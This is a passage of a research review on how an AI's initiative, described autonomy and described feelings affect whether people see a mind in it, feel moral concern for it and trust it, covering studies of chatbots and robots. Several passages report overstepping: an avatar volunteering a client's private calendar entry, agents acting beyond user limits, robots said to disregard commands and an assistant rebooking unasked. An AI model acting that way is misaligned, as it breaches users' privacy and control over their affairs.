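| AIs deserve respectful treatment | 0.44 | None | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.02 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | None, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.01, 0.003 | None, None |
| Support for bans | None | 0.30 | None, None | Lower (0.01), None |

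Autonomy still raised perceived sentience slightly. The effect in both of these experiments was about 0.25 (Cohen's *d*, calculated from the published test statistics), a fifth of its size in Experiment 1. It did not differ detectably between people who had read that Corion could feel and people who had read that it couldn't.

People seem to infer feeling from independence mainly when nobody has told them whether the AI can feel. Readers in Experiment 1 had to guess whether Corion could be in pain, and its independence was the best clue they had. In the later experiments the text told readers the answer, so they had little left to guess. The general measure of mind, half of which was about thinking, fits this interpretation. Autonomy still raised it considerably (*d* of roughly 0.7 to 0.8), apparently because readers continued to infer thought from independence even after the text had told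 them about feeling.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between separate experiments. The participants were different, and the news about AI had changed because ChatGPT came out before Experiment 3. Pauketat and colleagues mention the news as a possible reason why some other results changed. Reading the two sets of statements side by side may also have encouraged people to treat autonomy and sentience as separate matters. And people who have just read that Corion has no moods or emotions will tend to give it a low score for feeling simply because they were paying attention. The small remaining effect could therefore understate how much the autonomous Corion seemed to feel. A single experiment could settle this by varying whether participants are told that Corion is autonomous and, separately, whether they are told that it feels, that it doesn't, or nothing about feeling.

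If this reading is right, what an assistant's maker tells users about whether it feels could matter more than how often the assistant writes first. Ana's morning message doesn't mention whether the assistant has feelings, which puts her closer to the readers in Experiment 1. If she asked the assistant, it might well say it had none. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, note that language models often answer direct questions about their own consciousness with a standard denial. But a denial from the assistant itself might not work as well as a narrator's statement, because readers have no reason to doubt a fictional description.

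### Moral concern, harm and bans

In Experiment 1, people who had read about the autonomous Corion agreed more that AIs deserve respect (*d* = 0.44) and that fairness applies to them (*d* = 0.33). Reading one page about an invented assistant had therefore shifted their opinions about AIs in general. Sentience had similar effects on moral concern in the later experiments. In the largest experiment, the version of Corion with neither autonomy nor sentience prompted the least concern, but the version with both did not prompt significantly more than the versions with one. An AI that acts independently may attract some moral concern even without any suggestion that it can suffer.

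Exploratory analyses suggest that autonomy raised moral concern partly by making Corion seem more sentient. But people gave all their ratings in one sitting, and the researchers did not vary perceived sentience directly, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, and other research has found that it makes robots seem more threatening. The effects were small, and in Experiment 4 autonomy explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where the text did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers there assumed a sentient Corion would also be autonomous, and found that threatening.

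Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans on advanced AI in any of the three experiments. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4, so it may have no reliable effect. Opinions on AI policy may be too settled for a story about one assistant to change them.

The researchers averaged all 42 effects from the four experiments and got 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages combine very different effects, including autonomy's effect on perceived autonomy, which mostly confirms that people had read the text, and its negligible effect on support for bans. Sentience still had the larger average when the researchers left out the ratings of autonomy and sentience. The averages reasonably support the conclusion that sentience mattered more than autonomy overall, but they don't show how much either would change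 how Ana sees her assistant.

### From Corion to a calendar reminder

The main obstacle to applying these results to proactive assistants is that Corion was much more independent than they are. It switched itself on, abandoned the work people had given it and took up a subject that interested it. Ana's assistant, by contrast, checks her calendar and sends her a reminder.

The text described the autonomous Corion as starting interactions unasked and as having inner goals, motivations and self-direction. No version varied these traits separately, so initiative could have produced much of the effect or none of it. The comparison Corion could never turn itself on, which makes it more inert than any chatbot people use. Ordinary reactive and proactive assistants both fall between the two Corions, and they probably differ from each other much less than the two Corions did.

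The wording also matters, because participants read that Corion "decided" to change its goal, which states outright that it makes decisions. Ana sees only a message and must infer whether anything decided to send it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that an assistant that switches unprompted between helper and friend could seem more autonomous, but they did not test this or any other behaviour of a working system.

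### What a chatbot writes about itself

If people mostly infer feeling when they lack better clues, the text of a message may matter more than whether someone asked for it. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, tested which features of a chatbot's text make it seem conscious. They held 39 conversations with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus and picked out 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and a distinct point of view. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated from 1 to 5 how conscious each passage made the AI seem.

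The researchers ran a separate regression on each person's ratings to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered them. The eight features predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 people to a statistically significant degree. Self-reflection, in which the model treated itself as a distinct entity and examined its own inner states, significantly influenced the ratings of 39 of the 82, and emotionality significantly influenced those of 35. Both mostly raised perceived consciousness. Knowledge significantly influenced the ratings of 39 and mostly lowered them.

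Emotionality here means the model expressing its own feelings. Passages that showed empathy for the user made no clear difference to how conscious the model seemed. An assistant that writes "that sounds like a stressful morning" should therefore seem less conscious than one that writes "I was worried you'd miss it", even though both are friendly.

These results suggest that an assistant's initiative and the content of its message could have opposite effects on whether it seems conscious to Ana. The message she received consists almost entirely of facts about appointments, the kind of text that made Claude seem less conscious. To make the assistant seem more conscious, its maker could add a remark such as "I nearly missed this one, and I should have checked sooner." *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) would class that remark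 as self-assessment, or text suggesting that a system can evaluate its own abilities and actions. If Ana then said that the assistant seemed to have feelings, the added remark would be a likelier cause than the assistant's initiative, because the appointments and the timing of the message would be the same.

Kang and colleagues say in their discussion that AI seemed more conscious when it behaved in "autonomous, proactive, and unexpected" ways. But proactivity was not among the eight features, and participants read extracts from conversations rather than receiving unprompted messages themselves. The closest feature was unexpectedness, which meant surprising connections between ideas, not surprising timing. The researchers sorted participants into seven groups, and one of these responded strongly to unexpectedness. This fits the earlier experiments on unpredictable gadgets, but only for some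 people.

The study is also limited because the researchers chose passages without rewriting them to vary one feature at a time, so a passage full of self-reflection may have differed in other ways that nobody scored. All the passages came from a single model. Participants also differed in which features influenced them and in which direction. Fluent writing, for example, made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another.

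That variety is another reason to be careful with simulated users, such as those in the experiments by Yan and colleagues. When Kang and Kim had nine language models each rate the same 99 passages 30 times, 268 of the 270 sets of ratings most resembled those of the same human group, the one that gave the most weight to self-reflection. Language models standing in for people would therefore have missed most of the differences between those people.

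Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, argue that people readily credit something with experience once it shows language, reasoning and self-reflection, even if it has no body. When these abilities are missing, people discount other evidence, so fish and octopuses get less credit than their behaviour warrants. On this view, people would readily attribute experience to a proactive assistant that writes well and seems to plan. However, this is a proposal based on a review of other people's studies, and the Korean results fit only part of it. Self-reflection made many participants more inclined to attribute experience, but displays of knowledge tended to make them less inclined to do so. Gray, Gray and Wegner's respondents also credited a dog with plenty of experience, though it can't speak or reason aloud.

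### How many people think AI can feel

Experiments show what changes people's judgements about whether an AI feels, but not how many people think one does. In the longest-running US survey on the subject, Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asks adults whether sentient AI already exists. In 2021, 18 per cent thought it did. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) puts the 2023 figure at about one in five. In the latest round, from late 2024, 17 per cent of a nationally representative sample said yes, 45 per cent said no and 38 per cent were not sure. The share who said yes hardly changed over those three years, even though many people began using chatbots daily.

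*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports those latest figures alongside answers from a second sample, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Only 11 per cent of that sample thought that sentient AI exists. The Corion experiments also recruited their participants through Prolific, so the general public might credit Corion with more of a mind than those participants did. The differences between the groups in each experiment are more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to read different descriptions, but they could also be larger or smaller in the general population.

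Other questions produce much higher figures. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which 67 per cent of respondents saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, though that is a much weaker view than believing it is. At the end of Kang and colleagues' own study, 46 per cent of participants chose 4 or 5 out of 5 for the likelihood that Claude 3 Opus has subjective consciousness, and only 9 per cent called it completely unlikely. They had just rated 99 passages for signs of consciousness, which may have made the idea seem less strange.

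People who knew more about language models, or used them more often, gave higher likelihoods in the Korean study (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). This counts against the idea that familiarity weakens the impression, although people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also be more inclined to use one. Of the two American samples, however, the Prolific group had far more people who had talked with an AI (64 per cent against 29) but fewer who believed in sentient AI.

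Rainie and Husser (2026) report the newest figures in *The Rise of AI Companions*. They screened about 4,000 American adults in May 2026 and found that 27 per cent used AI for company or emotional support. Of the 1,000 such users who completed the survey, 36 per cent agreed that AI "cares about my well-being" (17 per cent strongly and 19 per cent somewhat), about as many disagreed, and 26 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The other 73 per cent of adults did not get the question, so the survey shows only that roughly one American adult in ten uses AI for emotional or social purposes and thinks it cares about their well-being.

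Fifty-three per cent of the heaviest users agreed, compared with 12 per cent of the lightest. Agreement was also higher among people with few social connections (46 per cent) than among those with many (30 per cent), as the three-factor theory would predict if wanting company leads people to see minds. In both cases, the causation could run the other way, since someone who believes that an AI cares has more reason to talk to it and perhaps less reason to go out.

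A user may also agree that a chatbot cares without believing that it feels, because its words are kind or its advice is useful, just as people say that a good hotel cares about its guests. In the same survey, 27 per cent said that AI sometimes seems to want to keep them talking. They may have been attributing a mind to the AI, but they could equally have been describing the aims of the company behind it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of highly engaged users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, found that people denied that their chatbots had "real" human qualities while describing relationships with them. A survey that asked only whether AI cares would probably have counted some of these users as believing that it feels.

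## Robots that act without being asked

A robot that joins in unasked is in the same room as the people it interrupts. It can turn its head, point or roll into somebody's path, which might make its initiative look more like a decision than a message on Ana's phone does. Phones can also speak, however, and in Gary's experiments with Robovie, the source of the robot's speech mattered, but not the source of its movement or gaze.

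Several of the studies below compare a robot that waits to be asked with the same robot taking the initiative. None of the studies includes all four versions of an assistant needed to test whether a body strengthens the effect of initiative: one that waits and one that acts unasked, each with and without a body.

### An escape room in Hamburg

Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, gave pairs of volunteers 45 minutes, plus another 15 if they wanted, to solve four puzzles in a mock office and find a computer password. Their helper was NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot with hands and an LED face, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. NICO could talk, point and look up facts about objects in the room, but it did not have the solutions.

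With 14 of the pairs, NICO replied only to remarks that contained its name. With the other 14, it replied to everything anyone said, and if 90 seconds passed without any interaction, it asked how they were getting on and whether it could help. The two versions overlapped, because the reactive NICO also spoke unprompted when it passed on scheduled hints. The proactive NICO often answered remarks that people had meant for each other, which is closer to interrupting a conversation than to starting one. Each pair also heard beforehand how to interact with its version, so the interruptions can't have been a complete surprise.

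The average number of interactions rose from about 29 to 98, partly because the robot was set up to treat every remark as addressed to it. But participants' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly overall for animacy, warmth, competence, likeability or any other questionnaire measure.

Initiative may still have made a difference. The proactive NICO scored 3.21 out of 5 for animacy and the reactive one 2.86, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation (*d* ≈ 0.48). With 28 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of medium size.

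Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the reactive robot solved all the puzzles (93 per cent), compared with 10 of the 14 with the proactive one (71 per cent). Vitry and colleagues report a *p* value of .077, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the robot's behaviour made no difference. But that value matches a test that treats the 56 participants as independent, and partners succeeded or failed together. Counting the 28 pairs instead gives a *p* value of about .33, so the three-pair gap may well be due to chance.

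### What the questionnaires measure

The ratings came from two questionnaires that are common in robot research. In the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, people rate a robot on five-point scales between opposite adjectives. Its five parts cover anthropomorphism (for example, machinelike or humanlike), animacy (stagnant or lively), likeability (unfriendly or friendly), perceived intelligence (foolish or sensible) and perceived safety, for which people rate how anxious or relaxed they feel. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from 2017, people rate how well words such as "compassionate", "reliable" and "scary" fit a robot, and their answers give scores for warmth, competence and discomfort.

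Neither Godspeed nor RoSAS measures mind attribution. People can like a robot or feel safe near it without thinking it has mental states. A few items come close, such as "conscious" in Godspeed and "feeling" in RoSAS, but researchers usually average them with others, such as how elegantly the robot moves. Ratings on other items may simply describe the robot's behaviour accurately. Being responsive counts towards animacy in Godspeed and towards competence in RoSAS, and a robot that answers everything is more responsive than one that waits to hear its name. Paired adjectives can also be ambiguous. Stapels and Eyssel (2021) point out in *Robocalypse?* that someone who picks the midpoint between "dislike" and "like" may have no feelings about the robot, or strong feelings both ways.

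A humanlike appearance can raise a robot's mind ratings before it has done anything, even when people are asked directly whether it has a mind. In *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, Abubshait and Wiese (2017) showed 63 students on-screen faces that blended a man's face with a robot's head, and asked them to rate on an eight-point scale whether each had a mind. At the start, the mostly human face averaged 6.18 and the mostly robotic one 3.14. The researchers suspected that students were judging how much each face looked like that of a being with a mind, rather than whether it really had one. How reliably the eyes pointed to the place where a letter would appear made no significant difference to the ratings. A fair comparison between a humanoid robot and a phone assistant would therefore have to allow for appearance.

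### Newcomers and people who know robots

In the escape room, the two versions of NICO differed more when Vitry and colleagues split participants by their experience with robots. They counted 36 people as experienced (16 with the reactive NICO and 20 with the proactive one) and 20 as inexperienced (12 and 8, respectively). The table shows the ratings on which the two versions differed within each group.

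| Rating | Experience with robots | Reactive NICO | Proactive NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | Yes | 3.70 | 2.95 |
| Discomfort | Yes | 2.13 | 3.52 |
| Competence | No | 5.19 | 7.67 |
| Animacy | No | 2.60 | 3.26 |
| Discomfort | No | 3.44 | 2.59 |

Newcomers to robots found the proactive NICO livelier, more competent and less uncomfortable to be with, while people who knew robots found it less intelligent and more uncomfortable. Introverts and people new to escape rooms also rated it as more competent. Vitry and colleagues suggest that people who feel unsure of themselves welcome a robot that takes the lead, while confident people prefer one that waits. Newcomers' higher ratings for liveliness also fit the idea that familiarity weakens the impression of a mind, although they may have rated the robot as livelier only because it answered more often.

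These results are only suggestive, partly because there were so many comparisons. The researchers split the sample in two in four different ways and had eight ratings for each of the eight subgroups. About three of the 64 possible comparisons would look significant by chance. The researchers reported twelve significant differences, but the same people appear in all four splits, so a few unusual participants could have produced several of them. Participants also rated their own experience with robots after the session, so an hour with NICO could have changed their answers.

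The paper may also contain an error. The effect size and *p* value it gives for discomfort among experienced people match groups of 12 and 8, not 16 and 20. The finding holds if only the group sizes were swapped, but it reverses if the labels on the results were swapped.

### Steering people by moving

*Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) tested initiative that a robot expressed mainly through movement. Thirty people carried an object towards one of four handover points, and a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso came to meet them. In its reactive mode, the robot headed for the person's current position. In its anticipatory mode, it headed for where a model predicted the person would be over the next 2.5 seconds. In its proactive mode, it veered towards a handover point closer to itself to get the person to change course. Every participant experienced all three modes.

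The researchers analysed proactive trials for the two middle handover points. In 54 per cent of these trials, people changed course without the robot saying anything. In 30 per cent the robot gave way, and in the other 16 per cent it slowed down and asked which point the person preferred.

Participants rated the proactive mode higher for "humanlikeness" and "consciousness" (both *p* < .001), though most other ratings in that set did not differ. One participant said that "the robot moved as one of us would have". Another first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realised it was guiding them. This fits the idea that people see agency in behaviour that first surprises them and then makes sense.

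However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of initiative, because the proactive robot also had a preference about where to meet, pressed it on people who were heading elsewhere, and sometimes spoke. Participants gave a single rating for "consciousness", and some may have meant only that the robot seemed aware of them. They also met all three modes in one session, so they could compare the modes directly. This makes small differences easier to detect and may help explain why the Hamburg study, in which each person met only one version, found no overall effect.

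### Kind and curt versions of the same robot

A robot can make an unrequested remark kindly or curtly. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of the humanoid robot Pepper giving a man a timed attention test. The friendly Pepper had yellow eyes and offered encouragement such as "good job". The authoritarian one had red eyes, kept its gaze on the man and made remarks such as "time is running out". The neutral one looked away and made no comments during the test. Each of the 146 participants watched two of the three styles and chose which robot had more of each of the eighteen capacities from Gray, Gray and Wegner's study.

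The friendly and authoritarian robots both commented unasked, so they differed mainly in manner. Of the 43 people who compared these two, 95 per cent chose the friendly robot as more capable of joy and 91 per cent chose the authoritarian one as more capable of rage. Most also chose the friendly robot as more capable of consciousness (79 per cent) and thought (81 per cent). Manner therefore affected how capable of thinking a robot seemed, as well as which feelings people attributed to it.

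Most people also thought each commenting robot was more conscious than the neutral one (82 per cent for the friendly version and 77 per cent for the authoritarian one). The commenting robots' initiative could explain this, but so could the neutral robot's averted gaze and lack of gestures.

Participants had to choose one robot for every capacity, even if they thought neither had it. When comparing the friendly and neutral versions of Pepper, 88 per cent chose the friendly one as more capable of hunger, though presumably few thought that either could get hungry. The answers therefore show which robot participants saw as having more of a mind, but not whether they thought either had one.

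These choices were almost unrelated to the same people's Godspeed ratings and unrelated to how much they trusted the robots. The weak link with Godspeed is another reason not to treat it as a measure of mind attribution, though not a conclusive one, because a forced choice between two robots may correlate poorly with separate ratings of each.

### Stepping in, trust and threat

*Does It Affect You?* (Kraus, Betancourt and Minker, 2022) studied NAO, a small humanoid robot, as a tutor. It analysed data from 37 students, who had to work out the rule that decided whether a shape belonged to a group. NAO helped some students only when they asked. It offered others a hint, gave others a hint without asking first, and for the rest announced the rule and selected the answer on their screen. The researchers call this last behaviour intervention, and it is like moving Ana's appointment without asking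 her.

Trust in the NAO robot averaged 5.80 out of 7 when it waited for a request, 5.70 when it offered hints, 5.77 when it gave hints unasked and 5.26 when it intervened. According to the paper's abstract, high proactivity harms trust. But the differences between the four groups were not significant, and the intervention results come from about nine people. A safer conclusion is that intervention failed to build trust. Trust rose significantly during the experiment only among students who received hints unasked, and that comparison is loose because the starting score came from a questionnaire about general willingness to trust. Text-based studies of proactive dialogue have also found less trust in systems that take over.

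In one half of the session, NAO stepped in at one of three preset times, chosen at random. In the other half, it stepped in when software detected signs of confusion or frustration in the student's face. Students in the intervention group found the robot harder to understand when it was responding to their faces. The researchers had not told them about the face-reading beforehand, and even a sophisticated trigger can look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know about it.

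A robot that volunteers information can also disclose private details. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people videos of a session in which an on-screen robot avatar joined a client and a human coach. The avatar had access to the client's activity tracker and calendar. In one video it told the coach, unprompted, that an entry reading "date night" might indicate an intimate activity.

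Participants cared most about whether the client had approved the sharing in advance. They rated the avatar's handling of privacy at 4.17 and 4.75 out of 7 in the two videos with approval, and at 2.77 and 2.94 in the two without. Trust was also higher with approval. Whether the avatar volunteered information or waited for a question had no detectable effect on the privacy ratings. The researchers tested only four of the eight possible combinations of approval, openness about data and proactivity, so they couldn't fully separate the effects.

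People may like a robot more when it takes initiative without trusting it more. Stapels and Eyssel had 163 German students read about a home robot called VIVA, which either waited to hear its name before helping or greeted its owner and suggested playing music. Students liked the robot that took initiative more (5.18 against 4.76 out of 7), but they did not trust it significantly more. Its description also called it very autonomous, so the suggestion of music may not be why students liked it more.

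Autonomy had a much worse effect in *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017). The researchers showed American participants a video of robots performing tasks, and presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as only able to follow them. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They were also more opposed to robotics research.

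A robot that can refuse orders is very different from one that suggests music. People may object more to losing control than to initiative itself, which could explain VIVA's warmer reception. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different robots, measures and participants.

### From a robot to a phone

Comparing these studies does not reliably show whether having a body changes the effect of proactivity. The gap in animacy between proactive and reactive versions was about 0.48 standard deviations for NICO, which was in the room, and about 0.18 for the avatar that Nilgar and colleagues showed on a screen. But the gap for NICO was not statistically significant, and Nilgar and colleagues report no test of theirs. People also worked with NICO for most of an hour but only watched the avatar.

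Having a physical body might weaken the effect of a robot's behaviour on whether people see a mind in it. Cucciniello and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wallkötter and others, *A robot by any other frame*. According to its subtitle, framing and behaviour influence mind perception "in virtual but not real-world environments". Perhaps people in the same room as a robot have so much else to judge it by that its behaviour makes little difference.

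Some of the robots' effects depended on sharing a space with people. When NICO spoke, two people in the middle of a conversation had to deal with it immediately. Among participants used to language models, those with the reactive NICO solved the second puzzle in about 10 minutes, compared with 15 for those with the proactive one. This is another subgroup result, but it is plausible that interruptions slowed people down. Ana can leave a message unread until her meeting ends. However, people in the handover study could watch the robot change course and work out what it was trying to do. Ana sees only the finished message, so its wording has to convey the intent that a robot can show through gaze and movement.

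The findings about permission should carry over more easily, since they don't depend on a body. In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality of a task performed by a robot* (2019), fifty people experienced a robot doing four tasks with different degrees of independence. They preferred it to carry biscuits automatically, although they felt less in control when it did. But they did not want it to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, because that made them feel infantilised. Ana might feel the same if her assistant moved her dentist's appointment to four o'clock without asking, even if that time suited her.

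## Whether a perceived mind is trusted more

Trust has several parts, which can change independently. If the assistant moved Ana's dentist's appointment without asking, she could resent it and still think the assistant was excellent with calendars. Confidence in competence means she believes it can find a free slot and book it correctly. Belief in good intentions means she expects it to choose the slot that suits her, rather than one at a clinic that pays its maker. Willingness to take a risk means she would let it rebook without checking. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) uses a common definition that equates trust with this last part, the willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does.

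Ana might admire the assistant's skill but suspect a commercial motive, and still let it rebook a haircut because little is at stake. For a hospital appointment, she might check everything the assistant did, even if she thought it was capable and well-meaning.

An agent can also be competent without respecting the limits its user has set. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, points out that when an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent it at all. When agents overstepped in Oh and colleagues' study, for example, trust fell even though every task came out right. But participants gave a single rating of overall trust from 1 to 5, for which they were told to consider competence, reliability and faith, among other things, so the rating can't show which part of trust fell.

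### From initiative to agency to trust

Initiative may not make people trust an assistant more, even if it makes the assistant seem more like an agent and people trust agents more, because it could also reduce trust in other ways. Similarly, working late raises people's income, and a higher income tends to make people happier, but working late can still make them less happy because they sleep less.

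In the simplest mathematical model, the total effect of initiative on trust is *a* × *b* + *c*, where *a* is the effect of initiative on perceived agency, *b* is the effect of perceived agency on trust, and *c* is the effect of initiative on trust by every other route. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the route through agency adds 0.2. If *c* is −0.3, perhaps because unrequested help makes people feel incompetent, the total is −0.1, so initiative lowers trust overall.

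The value of *b* may also depend on why something seems to be an agent. In the gadget experiments, unpredictability made machines seem to have minds of their own, but erratic behavior is no reason to depend on a gadget. A study that raises perceived agency by telling people that a robot can plan may therefore provide little evidence about agency that people infer from a surprising message.

Correlations support the argument even less. If initiative correlates with perceived agency at 0.5, and perceived agency correlates with trust at 0.5, the correlation between initiative and trust could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

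### Money for robots that can plan or feel

The best evidence that perceived agency raises trust comes from two economic games. In the Trust Game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Suppose Ana starts with $10. If she sends all of it and the other player splits the resulting $30 equally, she ends up with $15. If the other player keeps everything, she has nothing. In the Dictator Game, Ana decides how much to give and gets nothing back, so the amount reflects generosity.

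Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had 730 Americans play both games with robots. Each participant met six robots that differed only in their pictures, which ranged from very mechanical to very human. Participants then rated each robot's agency and experience. They gave more in the Dictator Game to robots they saw as having more experience, and sent more in the Trust Game to robots they saw as having more agency. Perceived experience accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in giving, and perceived agency for 65 per cent of the variation in trusting.

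Those percentages are based on averages for six pictures, so they exaggerate how well a perceived mind predicts what any one person does. The robots that seemed to have the most agency were also the most pleasant to look at (a correlation of 0.90), so people may have trusted them for their pleasant faces instead.

To deal with this problem, the researchers ran another experiment with 150 new participants, in which they kept the picture the same and varied a written description. The four versions of the text differed in whether the robot was capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control" and whether it was capable of feeling pain. The researchers then repeated the test with a second picture. People sent more in the Trust Game to robots described as able to plan, and gave more in the Dictator Game to robots described as able to feel pain, whether or not the robot had the other ability.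 The differences among the four descriptions were statistically significant in both games (*p* < .001), but the article shows the amounts in a chart and gives no standardised effect size.

The experiment is good evidence that a belief about agency can change whether people take a risk on a machine, but it is less clear that more agency always brings more trust. A robot that can't plan or control itself can't decide to pay anybody back, so sending it money makes little sense. The experiment may have shown only that people distrust a machine without self-control. That would not help a proactive assistant much, because people already think reactive chatbots have some ability to plan. The robots also never acted unasked, and participants learned about their agency only from a sentence describing it.

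### Taking advice from ChatGPT

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied how much people rely on a familiar product, ChatGPT. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, no better than the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time.

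Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning, deciding and remembering, so this scale is similar to perceived agency. The other ten concerned experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope. ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Each extra point on the intelligence rating went with a rise of 0.31 percentage points in how often they switched to its advice, so someone who rated it 25 points higher would switch about 8 percentage points more often. Crediting it with more experience went with taking its advice less often. The coefficient for experience is −1.04 percentage points per point, but the statistical model let the effect of each rating depend on the other, so this figure appears to apply to someone who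 sees no intelligence in ChatGPT. For someone who gives it an average intelligence rating, the published coefficients imply a drop of roughly half a percentage point per point of experience. A separate analysis of individual answers found effects of almost equal size in opposite directions (0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience).

The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. They also asked participants directly about consciousness, and found strong evidence that those who think ChatGPT is conscious don't take its advice more often. Yet those people said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Researchers who only survey people about trust could therefore wrongly conclude that seeing consciousness in an AI makes people rely on it more.

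Nobody randomly assigned these beliefs, so the intelligence ratings may not have caused people to take advice. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports the same pattern in a threat-identification task, where a robot's advice had more influence on participants who judged it to be intelligent. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference.

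Seeming to understand feelings might matter more when people want advice on a divorce than when they ask for a population size. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,000 conversations on factual and personal subjects. A model's warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding what the user feels) all predicted trust. Affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) mainly predicted relational judgements, such as how close people felt to the model. Competence predicted trust but not how humanlike the model seemed, so people can come to trust a model more without seeing it as more human.

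### A car called Iris

Most discussions of this subject go back to *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed once they pressed a button. The rest had the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice that spoke at preset times. The experimenter read nearly the same script to people in the self-driving car without a voice.

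After a first drive, participants answered questions about trust and rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Students watched the videos and judged how startled the participants were. The researchers treated a smaller startle and a smaller rise in heart rate as signs of trust.

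| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car with name and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Stated trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The last three rows are standardised, so zero is the average for all participants. Letting the car drive itself is the change most like giving an assistant initiative. It greatly increased perceived mind (*d* = 1.44) and stated trust (*d* = 0.98), but did not make people significantly calmer in the crash (*p* = .56). Adding the name and voice made them calmer (*d* = 0.68) but did not significantly raise stated trust. Waytz and colleagues reported that trust rose with each step, but they combined stated trust and calmness into one measure, which hides this difference.

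Even the rise in stated trust is hard to interpret. People who had steered for themselves had not experienced the car driving, so it is unsurprising that they were less willing to let it take control. The questions about perceived mind also covered abilities that a self-driving car has and an ordinary car lacks. A friendly voice may also calm people after a crash without making them trust the car. The researchers limited their claim to trust in competence.

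Later studies have given mixed results. A 2026 paper, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, cites several experiments in which adding a voice made a system seem more human and more trustworthy. But *Driving With Agents* (2022) found that making an in-car agent more humanlike had no overall effect on trust or driving. Among very humanlike agents, people trusted those on a screen more than those with a physical body. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) also describes the evidence on humanlike features as mixed, and argues that useful communication is what helps people trust a system to the right degree.

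### Twenty-four hundred conversations with a chatbot

The largest test of the idea that people trust a more humanlike AI more found evidence against it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday matters such as food. The most humanlike version had a name and a warm manner, used emojis and slang, varied its response speed, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The least humanlike version was quick, neutral and factual. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

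People rated the humanlike version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike. They then played a Trust Game in which they could send the chatbot up to 100 points. The two groups sent almost exactly the same amount (*d* = 0.002), and further tests ruled out even a small effect of 0.2. The design did affect other behaviour, as people exchanged more messages with the humanlike version (*d* = 0.25).

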